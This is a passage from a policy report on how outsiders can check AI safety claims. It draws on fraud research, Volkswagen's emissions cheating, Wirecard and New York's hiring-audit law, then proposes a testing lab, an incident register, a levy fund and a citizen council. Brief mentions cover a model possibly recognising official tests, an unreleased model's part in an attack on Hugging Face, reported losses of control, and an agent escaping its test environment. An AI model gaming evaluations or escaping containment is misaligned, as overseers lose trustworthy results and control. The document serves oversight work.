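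Suppose this extra scrutiny revealed older frauds at 3% of former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny revealed them at 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny revealed a third of it, or less if the extra scrutiny also missed some.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) applied this method to real data in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* and also arrived at about a third, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. They estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year (7% to 14%). The figure rises to 41% if any misstatement beyond a clerical error counts. *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates that 10% to 22% of firms misreport each year.

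Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how much fraud each group exposes. The press exposed about 20 of the 216 known cases, or 9%. If only a third of frauds become known, reporters exposed about 3% of all frauds, and auditors slightly less. Outsiders added a good deal to what auditors found, but the two groups together still missed most fraud.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly. American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, were stricter than Europe's, so diesels sold in the United States seemed likely to be good examples. The council hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three of them.

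*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers fitted each car with portable equipment that sampled its exhaust on the road. The main instrument, a Horiba OBS-2200, measured NOx, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and unburned fuel. The engineers drove five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road, and drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers to Washington State and back. They also put two of the cars through the official test at the California regulator's laboratory, where rollers let the wheels turn while the car stays in place.

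| Car | NOx in the laboratory (limit about 0.044 g/km) | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The test was well designed. The Volkswagens passed in the laboratory and their computers reported no faults, so a broken car was unlikely to explain the road results. The engineers ran their portable equipment alongside the laboratory's on the Passat to check that the readings agreed. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones. The BMW met the limit on most routes, which showed that a diesel could do so.

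The work was inexpensive. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Using a state laboratory may have kept the cost down.

The engineers didn't know why the cars polluted so much. In their May 2014 report, they identified the cars only by letter, accused nobody of cheating and limited their conclusions to the three cars. Regulators took more than a year to find the cause. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and began a voluntary recall in December 2014. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. Federal and state officials then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until Volkswagen explained the excess emissions. In September 2015, the company admitted that it had programmed its cars to cheat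 on emissions tests.

The cars' software detected official emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, about 482,000 cars sold in the United States had this "defeat device". Reportedly, 11 million cars had it worldwide.

Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains how official checks missed Volkswagen's software for recognizing emissions tests. Carmakers tested their own cars after sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Testing more cars the same way wouldn't have helped, because the software would have recognized those tests too.

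According to the European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), most EU member states did no further tests to explain the large gap between diesel emissions in the laboratory and on the road.

### Wirecard

American regulators followed up the Volkswagen findings, but a German regulator took action against the people who questioned Wirecard, a payments company. Wirecard claimed to earn much of its profit through partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, and the accounting firm EY approved its accounts for about a decade.

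Dan McCrum of the Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In January 2019, using documents from a whistleblower in Singapore, the newspaper reported that Wirecard staff there were suspected of forging contracts. Some of the later checks needed no inside access. A reporter who went to the address of one partner in the Philippines found the home of a retired seaman and his family. In October 2019, the newspaper published internal records that listed 34 clients of a partner in Dubai. Reporters contacted the clients, and many said they had never heard of the partner.

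BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded in February 2019 by banning new bets against Wirecard shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers, alleging market manipulation. BaFin had some grounds for suspicion, because short sellers profit from alarming stories and some seemed to have placed their bets just before the articles appeared. A law firm hired by the newspaper found no evidence that its reporters had colluded with short sellers. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

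Formal auditors produced the proof that money was missing. In October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't confirm that most of the profits attributed to the partners were real. In June, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm €1.9 billion in cash that Wirecard said was in two Philippine banks. The banks said the documents were fake, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

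Auditors normally confirm a company's cash balance by asking the bank directly. The Financial Times reported that EY had failed to do this with a Singapore bank for three years, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. The reporters couldn't make a bank disclose a balance, but their work led to the special audit.

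### New York City's audits of hiring software

A law that requires public audits should spare outsiders this kind of investigation. New York City has enforced such a law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers can't use this software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

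The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but doesn't set a pass mark.

Students checked 391 employers' websites, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city, and the students found 14 audits and 12 notices to candidates among those 267. Most of the audits showed ratios above the federal warning level, but this isn't very reassuring because employers with bad results have more reason not to publish them.

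The students couldn't tell why an audit was missing. The employer might not use such software, might be breaking the law, or might have decided that the law didn't apply to its software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says the law leaves that decision entirely to employers. Some employers had stopped using these tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. *Null Compliance* (2024), the study behind the students' figures, is named for the uncertainty about missing audits. At least 116 audits were public by November 2024, but nobody had a list of the employers that should have published one.

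The audits that did appear were hard to compare because the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance site RiskTemplate, reports that among 32 companies, the city's consumer agency had found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones.

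The agency had particular trouble spotting employers that disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described the agency as having more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner. Those changes could help, but they don't show that more employers now publish audits.

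This case supports formal oversight as much as outside scrutiny. The students showed that published audits were rare, but it took a public auditor to establish that the city was failing to enforce the law.

### False alarms and what only officials found

Outsiders can also do serious harm when they are wrong. In November 1986, the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that the Audi 5000 could speed up by itself, and showed an accelerator pedal moving with no foot on it. The program didn't tell viewers that an expert working for people suing Audi had made the pedal move by drilling into the transmission and connecting compressed air. In 1989, federal investigators concluded that most such accidents happened because drivers pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. By 1991, Audi's American sales had fallen from about 74,000 cars a year to about 12,000. If the program had fully disclosed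 how the demonstration worked, other engineers could have challenged it immediately.

Regulators have found many cases of emissions cheating without outside help. Yacobucci notes that the EPA has repeatedly caught companies using defeat devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973 and seven makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998. After the Volkswagen scandal broke in 2015, regulators changed their tests and found more cheating at the company. The California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* describes evidence of defeat devices in larger 3.0-liter engines, which the West Virginia team hadn't tested. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the company then told officials that all its U.S. 3.0-liter diesels since 2009 had a defeat device.

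Other wrongdoing leaves little for an outsider to measure. The 2023 fraud study gives the example of the auction house Sotheby's, which secretly fixed prices with its rival Christie's. Bidders could see the commission on a painting but not the agreement behind it. The study credits a long Justice Department investigation with exposing it.

### What carries over to AI

AI testers can copy the West Virginia team's method. They first run a developer's published evaluation and check that they get roughly the same score. Then they change one condition at a time, such as the language or the length of the conversation. If a model does well on the developer's questions and badly on equivalent ones, the testers have a result like the one for Volkswagen's cars. As with the cars, they may not know the cause. The model may have recognized the official test, or the developer may have trained it on similar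 questions without meaning to cheat.

AI is harder to test than Volkswagen's cars were. Volkswagen's software looked for signs of a laboratory test, such as the position of the steering wheel, so engineers could avoid triggering it by taking the car for an ordinary drive. A language model may pick up subtler signs, such as the wording of a question. The cars also stayed much the same for years, unlike a chatbot, and the engineers could compare their results with a legal limit in grams per kilometer.

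AI differs most from the Volkswagen case in what outsiders can test. Anyone can rent a diesel car, but nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the unreleased research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. For models used only inside a company, the fraud cases are a better guide than Volkswagen. Exposing problems with these models will probably depend on employees, officials and affected third parties, such as Hugging Face. Reporters can still check any part of a company's story that involves someone else. If a developer says that outside experts approved a safeguard, a reporter can ask those experts, much as the Financial Times contacted Wirecard's supposed clients.

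Auditors of AI companies can repeat EY's mistake if they accept records chosen by the company and don't check them against another source. METR's investigators faced a version of this problem when OpenAI first gave them an incomplete set of transcripts, and they asked for more. An AI auditor often has no outside source, like a bank, to ask, because the developer keeps most of the logs. It would help if auditors drew their own samples from the original records, though a dishonest company could still alter those records.

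The White House accord avoids one of New York's problems, because the public knows which six companies signed it. But it doesn't specify which models an audit must cover. If a company publishes nothing about a particular model, outsiders will be in much the same position as the students, unable to tell whether the model passed, failed or never had an audit.

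## Institutions that would build public assessment capacity

Most outside testing of AI safeguards has relied on a single grant, a batch of free computing credits or an employee willing to risk a job. A group that wants to test the same chatbot every year needs steadier support. The table lists what such a group needs and an institution that could supply each item.

| Need | Institution | Closest existing model | Powers | Main weakness |
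|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An office that vets researchers | Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Order a company to hand over records | Covers few chatbots so far |
| Legal protection | A safe harbor written into law | The EU's code of practice, which is voluntary | Stop lawsuits and account bans against good-faith testers | Someone has to decide who acts in good faith |
| Skills | A regulator for AI auditors | The US accounting oversight board | License, inspect and fine auditors | Industry or politicians may gain control of it |
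| Computing | A shared testing laboratory | Laboratories that check phones for spyware | None over companies | Companies can close its accounts |
| Steady money | A pooled fund paid by levy | The fee that pays for the accounting board | Collect the levy and choose who gets it | Companies may lobby to cut it |
| Incident records | A public register | US crash reports for automated vehicles | Demand reports and fine companies for omissions | Companies may leave things out |
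| Someone obliged to answer | A permanent citizen council | Alaska's Prince William Sound council | Visit sites, commission studies and demand written replies | Can't order repairs |

California has the most detailed American plan for some of these. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked four outside experts to help the state strengthen its AI safety laws. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that their plan, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on November 16 and isn't legally binding. Wiblin, who supports the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature was due back on December 7 and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

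### A regulator for AI auditors

An auditor who offends an AI company may not get another contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes what evaluators tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

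American accounting had a similar problem when Enron collapsed. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that supervises the firms auditing listed companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. The board registers audit firms, sets standards and inspects some of the largest firms' audits every year. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory fee, which covered most of its roughly $400 million budget in 2025.

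Its inspectors found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Investors who read only the auditors' opinions couldn't have told which ones lacked enough evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with power to accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw accreditation. A second auditor could check an audit by repeating it with the same access. To reduce the risk of capture, many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. The body could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

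California has enacted a small part of this. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the final versions of AB 1405 and SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. From 2029, only registered auditors may assess a company's internal AI controls for compliance with state law. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep records for ten years. The state can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

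SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organization, whose members must show expertise in AI risk and report their funding sources every year. Neither law requires an AI company to be audited. A company that is audited can cite the audit if someone sues over harm from its model, but the audit is not conclusive.

Investigating complaints is much weaker than routinely inspecting audits, because a company that has received a lenient audit won't complain. The November plan would go further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also license verifiers, could revoke their licenses, and would require them to give regulators their unredacted findings.

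Public assessors should watch how the state defines an audit. AB 1405 covers assessments of internal controls, so it probably doesn't cover a newspaper that tests a chatbot through an ordinary account. A university group that judges whether a company's procedures comply with state law might be less sure whether it is covered. A written exemption for unpaid public-interest work would remove the doubt.

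Strict rules also have drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. There may be too few auditors as well. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a Chicago Tribune column, argues that the state's audit law relies on a profession that doesn't exist. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, since they already have many of the skills and might welcome the income.

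The PCAOB's history shows how a regulator can be compromised. Some of its employees leaked lists of planned inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, which paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and other misconduct. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, though the final law left it in place. An AI regulator would face companies with at least as much political influence as accounting firms have.

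Outsiders can start checking auditors without waiting for a regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend paying independent watchdogs to publish reviews of audit quality at least quarterly. A watchdog could apply the eight questions for reading an audit to every published audit, and check whether each describes its method in enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat it.

### A shared testing laboratory

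A shared laboratory could lend engineers, statisticians, test accounts and computers to local newspapers, parents' groups and disability charities. A local newspaper, for example, may have a good tip about a chatbot but nobody who can calculate its failure rate.

Journalists who investigate spyware already get technical help from outside labs. In 2021, 17 news organizations investigated a leaked list of phone numbers that clients of the Israeli company NSO Group may have chosen for surveillance. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto independently reviewed Amnesty's method. NSO disputed the findings, but the reporters had technical evidence that few newsrooms could have produced themselves.

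An AI laboratory could work in much the same way. A newsroom or community group would propose a safety claim to test, and a panel of editors, researchers and community representatives would choose among the proposals. Laboratory staff would design the test with the group that proposed the claim, and a second team would check the results. The laboratory would publish every completed test within six months, including those that found no problem, so that failures don't get all the attention. It would leave work on biological weapons to a government institute.

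The computing for a single study can be inexpensive. Adan and colleagues report that Sunbird AI, the Ugandan group that tested speech recognition, used about 20 hours on high-end processors for one study. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $60. Continued access is harder to secure. One African benchmark relied on free credits from two providers, and another on credits and grants from five sources, each with its own application and time limit. None of the five African benchmarking projects had secured computing beyond its current work.

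A public computing service could help the public assess AI safeguards. California has planned one, CalCompute, to widen access to the computers that AI research needs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the November plan would pay for it with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, which is a poor idea while they are voluntary. A small charge on revenue wouldn't discourage companies from having them.

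The laboratory would have no power over companies, so a company could close the laboratory's accounts or learn to recognize them and treat them differently. The laboratory could reduce this risk by having partner groups test through their members' own accounts, where the law and the company's terms allow it. The laboratory's choices would also largely determine which subjects get tested. If its panel kept choosing teen safety over errors in immigration advice, few groups could afford to test immigration advice themselves.

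### A pooled fund paid by levy

In a pooled fund, companies pay into one account and an independent board decides who receives the money. The company being tested can't choose the tester or withhold payment after a bad result. Siegel-Singh favors this approach, and Anthropic has endorsed it.

The best evidence for having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles when the true figure was 59%. For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met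 the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much pooled payment would achieve alone. Rechecking a smokestack reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgment about whether an AI model is deceptive. Still, the experiment supports California's proposal to consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors.

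A levy on revenue could raise useful amounts. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) put the American generative AI industry at $25 billion. A 0.1% levy on that would have raised $25 million. The fund could keep separate accounts for official audits and public assessment, since auditors would otherwise probably take most of the money. Grants of three to five years would let testers follow a safeguard through several versions.

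Insurers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any one payment model, but they note that insurers have strong financial reasons to measure risk accurately. However, an insurer cares mainly about losses it might have to cover, so it may have little interest in a chatbot that gives poor answers in Tagalog if nobody is likely to sue.

The fund's main weakness is that most of its money would come from a handful of companies. They could threaten to leave the state, or press legislators to cut the levy after an embarrassing finding. Setting the levy rate in law for several years would help, as would a reserve large enough to pay for completing any test under way.

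### A public incident register

The public learned that OpenAI had reported more than 80 losses of control only because California's attorney general sued the company. A register to which companies must report such incidents would give the public these figures without a lawsuit.

California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. The November plan would cover more types of incidents and shorten the usual deadline to 48 hours.

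American rules for automated vehicles are a better model for a public register. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and it publishes the data. Companies can ask it to withhold some details as confidential business information. Tesla has requested this for its crash descriptions, so readers can see that a crash happened but often not why.

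Companies may also omit the most serious facts from their incident reports. In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The agency could punish the omission because Cruise had a duty to report the crash, but a fine that small wouldn't worry a large AI company.

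An AI register could work in two stages. The company would send officials a short notice within 48 hours, and a public entry would follow within 30 days unless officials gave a written reason for delay. The entry would list the product and version, which safeguard failed, who noticed, and whether anyone had tested the repair. The register would include near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage. Outsiders could also submit reports, which would be labeled to show whether anyone had reproduced the failure.

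To compare companies' incident counts, readers would need to know how much each company uses its systems. Suppose one company reports 40 incidents in ten million hours of agent use and another reports five in half a million hours. The first has eight times as many incidents, but its rate is four per million hours, compared with ten for the second. Even the rates could mislead, because a company with poor monitoring would notice fewer incidents. Officials would have to inspect some logs themselves to find out which companies were under-reporting.

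### A permanent citizen council

Most citizens' assemblies disband after a few weekends, so they cannot check later whether a company kept its promises. A permanent council could follow one safeguard for years and employ staff who understand it.

Alaska has had such a council since 1989. In March of that year, the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Many residents blamed complacency by the industry and its regulators, and they formed the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. In 1990 the council signed a contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the pipeline and the tanker terminal. The contract gives the council access to the terminal and guarantees its independence for as long as oil flows through the pipeline.

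The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 put citizen oversight into federal law. It makes approval of the industry's oil spill plans depend on the industry's continued funding of that oversight. It also provides for written reasons within five days when the industry's side rejects a citizen council's recommendation. The Prince William Sound council operates under the act as an approved alternative to the body that Congress designed, and the Coast Guard certifies it every year. The act bars councils from suing, except to enforce contracts.

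Alyeska initially paid the council $2 million a year and now pays about $4 million. The council has fewer than 20 staff, and its 18 member organizations include towns, Alaska Native groups, fishing associations and environmental groups. The staff and their contractors review spill plans, watch drills and commission research.

Its record is good, though it shares the credit with regulators and industry. In the 1990s, the council used its research to challenge Alyeska's claim that the terminal was only a minor source of the benzene in Valdez's air. Federal rules followed, and Alyeska installed equipment to capture vapors from tankers. The council also joined the industry and government in a study of tanker risks, which led to a rescue tug being stationed near the entrance to the Sound. It later pressed successfully for radar to detect icebergs.

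The council also gives employees a place outside the company to raise safety concerns. Current and former workers did so after heavy snow damaged vents on the terminal's oil tanks in 2022. The council hired Billie Garde, a lawyer who specializes in safety culture, and published her critical report in 2023. Employees of AI companies have no comparable outside body with its own staff and a right to visit company sites.

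France has about 35 local information commissions for its nuclear sites. The government encouraged them from 1981, and a 2006 law gave them a firm legal basis. The president of the local département's council sets up each commission. At least half of the members are elected officials, and the rest include environmental groups, trade unions and experts. A commission can order its own measurements and studies, and the plant's operator and the nuclear regulator must give it the documents it needs.

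French commissions have less money than Alaska's council. Local governments and the state pay for them, and the nuclear regulator's contribution has been around €1 million a year for all of them together. The 2006 law allowed them to receive a share of the tax on nuclear plants, but they have spent years asking the government for it. Some commissions have still done serious technical work. The one at Fessenheim, for example, hired independent scientists to examine the plant's ten-year safety inspections. Others have few staff and mostly hear presentations from the operator.

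An AI council would need a budget like that of Alaska's council and a legal right to documents, as in France. It might have 24 members, half nominated by groups such as parents, nurses, unions and speakers of less common languages, and half chosen by lot. Members would serve staggered three-year terms so that newcomers could learn from continuing members. Technical staff would read audits, repeat outside tests and visit companies under confidentiality rules. Developers would have 30 days to accept a recommendation or publish reasons for rejecting it.

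This is harder for AI than for oil or nuclear power. Fishing families in Alaska know how another spill would harm them, and they keep coming to meetings. People harmed by chatbots are scattered and may not know that others have had the same problem. The council also couldn't order developers to make changes. If developers acknowledged every recommendation but changed nothing, the council's main recourse would be to publish that record and send it to a regulator.

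### Government institutes as a base

Building on government AI institutes would be quicker than creating new institutions. The institutes already employ people who can test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and some institutes have access that no newsroom will get.

The UK AI Security Institute has the strongest technical capacity of these institutions. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and that it publishes more about its methods and findings than other government institutes. Its free evaluation software, Inspect, could also be used by a small laboratory. But the institute is part of a government department and relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. A minister who wants AI investment could restrict what it publishes, and a company that dislikes its findings could withdraw access.

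The American equivalent has lost much of its public role. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new director lost the job within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out an executive order. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the center to the White House.

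In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, and both could be right. The account of this arrangement comes from two unnamed former officials. It is easier to confirm that the center's reports have stopped, since Congress began asking why in August.

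The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can send it formal warnings, which gives outside researchers a possible route to the office. However, the office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States.

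The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review evidence but don't inspect companies. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel hasn't shown it is independent of governments or industry. The panel's July report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests. It also warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers. Dignum isn't hostile to the idea of the panel, since she served on the UN body that recommended creating it. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this proves that governments or industry have captured the panel.

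Of the four, the British institute would be the most useful partner for now. It could confirm a hazardous finding that a laboratory shouldn't publish, and train the laboratory's staff. The laboratory would still need its own money and right to publish, in case what happened to CAISSI also happened to the institute.

### How many staff public auditing needs

Stein and colleagues argue that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU may need hundreds of staff. They studied nine auditing regimes, including civil aviation, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. Public bodies also tended to do more of it when a few companies dominated the industry, because there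 were fewer audits to carry out.

Advanced AI seems to fit that description. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most sensitive tests, especially those that examine a model's internals. They estimate that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Private auditors under public supervision could check governance and run standard tests with ordinary access.

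The study describes its estimate of hundreds of staff as rough. It scales staff numbers from other industries to the $25 billion AI industry of 2024, although an industry's size doesn't determine how many audits it needs. The study also describes how existing regimes work but doesn't measure how well they work. Even so, one large public body could need as many people as worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI worldwide in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimated that number at only a few hundred, including 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo.

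### An illustrative budget

The budget below covers a small American laboratory and a citizen council in their first full year. The salaries and prices are assumptions, so the totals are only rough estimates.

| Item | Laboratory | Citizen council |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $1,200,000 (8 staff, average $150,000) | $790,000 (6 staff, average about $132,000) |
| Benefits and payroll taxes, 30% of salaries | $360,000 | $237,000 |
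| Computing and model access | $300,000 | – |
| Specialist reviewers | $240,000 (24 projects × 100 hours × $100) | – |
| Members' pay | – | $144,000 (24 members × 20 days × $300) |
| Members' travel and childcare | – | $120,000 (24 members × 20 days × $250) |
| Commissioned tests | – | $460,000 (4 × $115,000) |
| Public meetings, translation and publishing | – | $150,000 |
| Legal advice and insurance | $200,000 | $120,000 |
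| Office and equipment | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Reserve, 10% | $250,000 | $212,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,750,000** | **$2,333,000** |

The laboratory completes 24 projects a year, each testing five chatbots with 3,000 conversations per chatbot. At 25 cents per conversation, including automated scoring, the conversations cost $90,000 a year. Renting eight processors all year at $3 an hour each adds about $210,000. The specialists' 100 hours per project are enough for two people to score 1,000 conversations each, at three minutes per conversation. Each project costs about $115,000, which is what the council pays for its tests.

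Together the two bodies would cost about $5.1 million a year, or $4.6 million if the council's four tests are among the laboratory's 24. Salaries are the biggest uncertainty. Paying four of the laboratory's technical staff $150,000 more each would raise the laboratory's annual cost to about $3.6 million, and AI companies often pay far more than even those higher salaries.

The two bodies would together cost about $5 million a year, or about half of CAISSI's budget and 6% of the British institute's. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget according to AP. METR's $71 million in recent commitments would fund both bodies for about 14 years. A public inspectorate of 300 people, at $250,000 each including overheads, would cost $75 million a year.

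### Who should control, pay for and see the work

People who agree that AI companies need more outside scrutiny still disagree about who should be in charge of it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. CAISSI's troubles support his worry about White House control. But only a government can force a company to open its records, and a private body without that power can see them only if the company agrees. The PCAOB combines independence with legal power reasonably well, since it has powers from Congress but its own staff and income. Spreading appointments to an AI version among several governments would make it harder for any one of them to silence it.

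Philanthropy can start a laboratory within months, while a levy needs a law and may face years of litigation. But donors can lose interest, or favor research on extinction over research on errors in welfare advice. A levy is steadier and makes the industry pay for checks on its own products, but it gives legislators a way to punish the recipients. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions for the UN panel, so that no single government's money is tied to particular work. Donors to a laboratory could do the same until a levy exists.

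Secrecy is harder to settle because some details are too dangerous to publish. However, the American center stopped publishing assessments altogether, which also hid results that could have reassured people. An institute could publish the date, scope and overall result of every test, and withhold only the details that someone could misuse. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. For the most hazardous tests, a second institute in another country could make that judgment.

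The $5.1 million for a laboratory and a council could instead pay for about 20 more official inspectors, who could examine internal systems that no outsider will see. New York's experience with hiring software supports that option, since it took the state comptroller to show that the city was failing to enforce its law. Expanding CAISSI might well be the better use of the money if it could publish freely, but it can't at present, so the public wouldn't learn what the extra inspectors found. Legislatures should pay for inspectors in any case, because donors can't create powers of inspection.

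### What to build first

A donor with about $3 million a year should start with the laboratory. It needs no new law, and it could publish its first results within a year. It would be useful even if nobody built anything else, because reporters, researchers and attorneys general could use its tests. If money ran short, the laboratory could cut its projects from 24 a year to 12 and keep its statistician and security engineer, since mistakes in either job could discredit everything it published.

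A legislature should start with the incident register. It would cost the state much less than an inspectorate, and no private group can compel companies to report. The entries would also help the laboratory and official inspectors decide what to test. A register that began with only the largest developers would still cover many of the products people use.

The pooled fund should come next, before the laboratory's first grants run out. The citizen council can wait until the law requires companies to give it documents and answer its recommendations. Without those legal rights, members might spend their 20 days a year listening to company presentations, as members of some French commissions do. The auditor regulator will take the longest to build, but California's registry is due to open in 2027, and the state could add routine inspections to it without creating a new agency.
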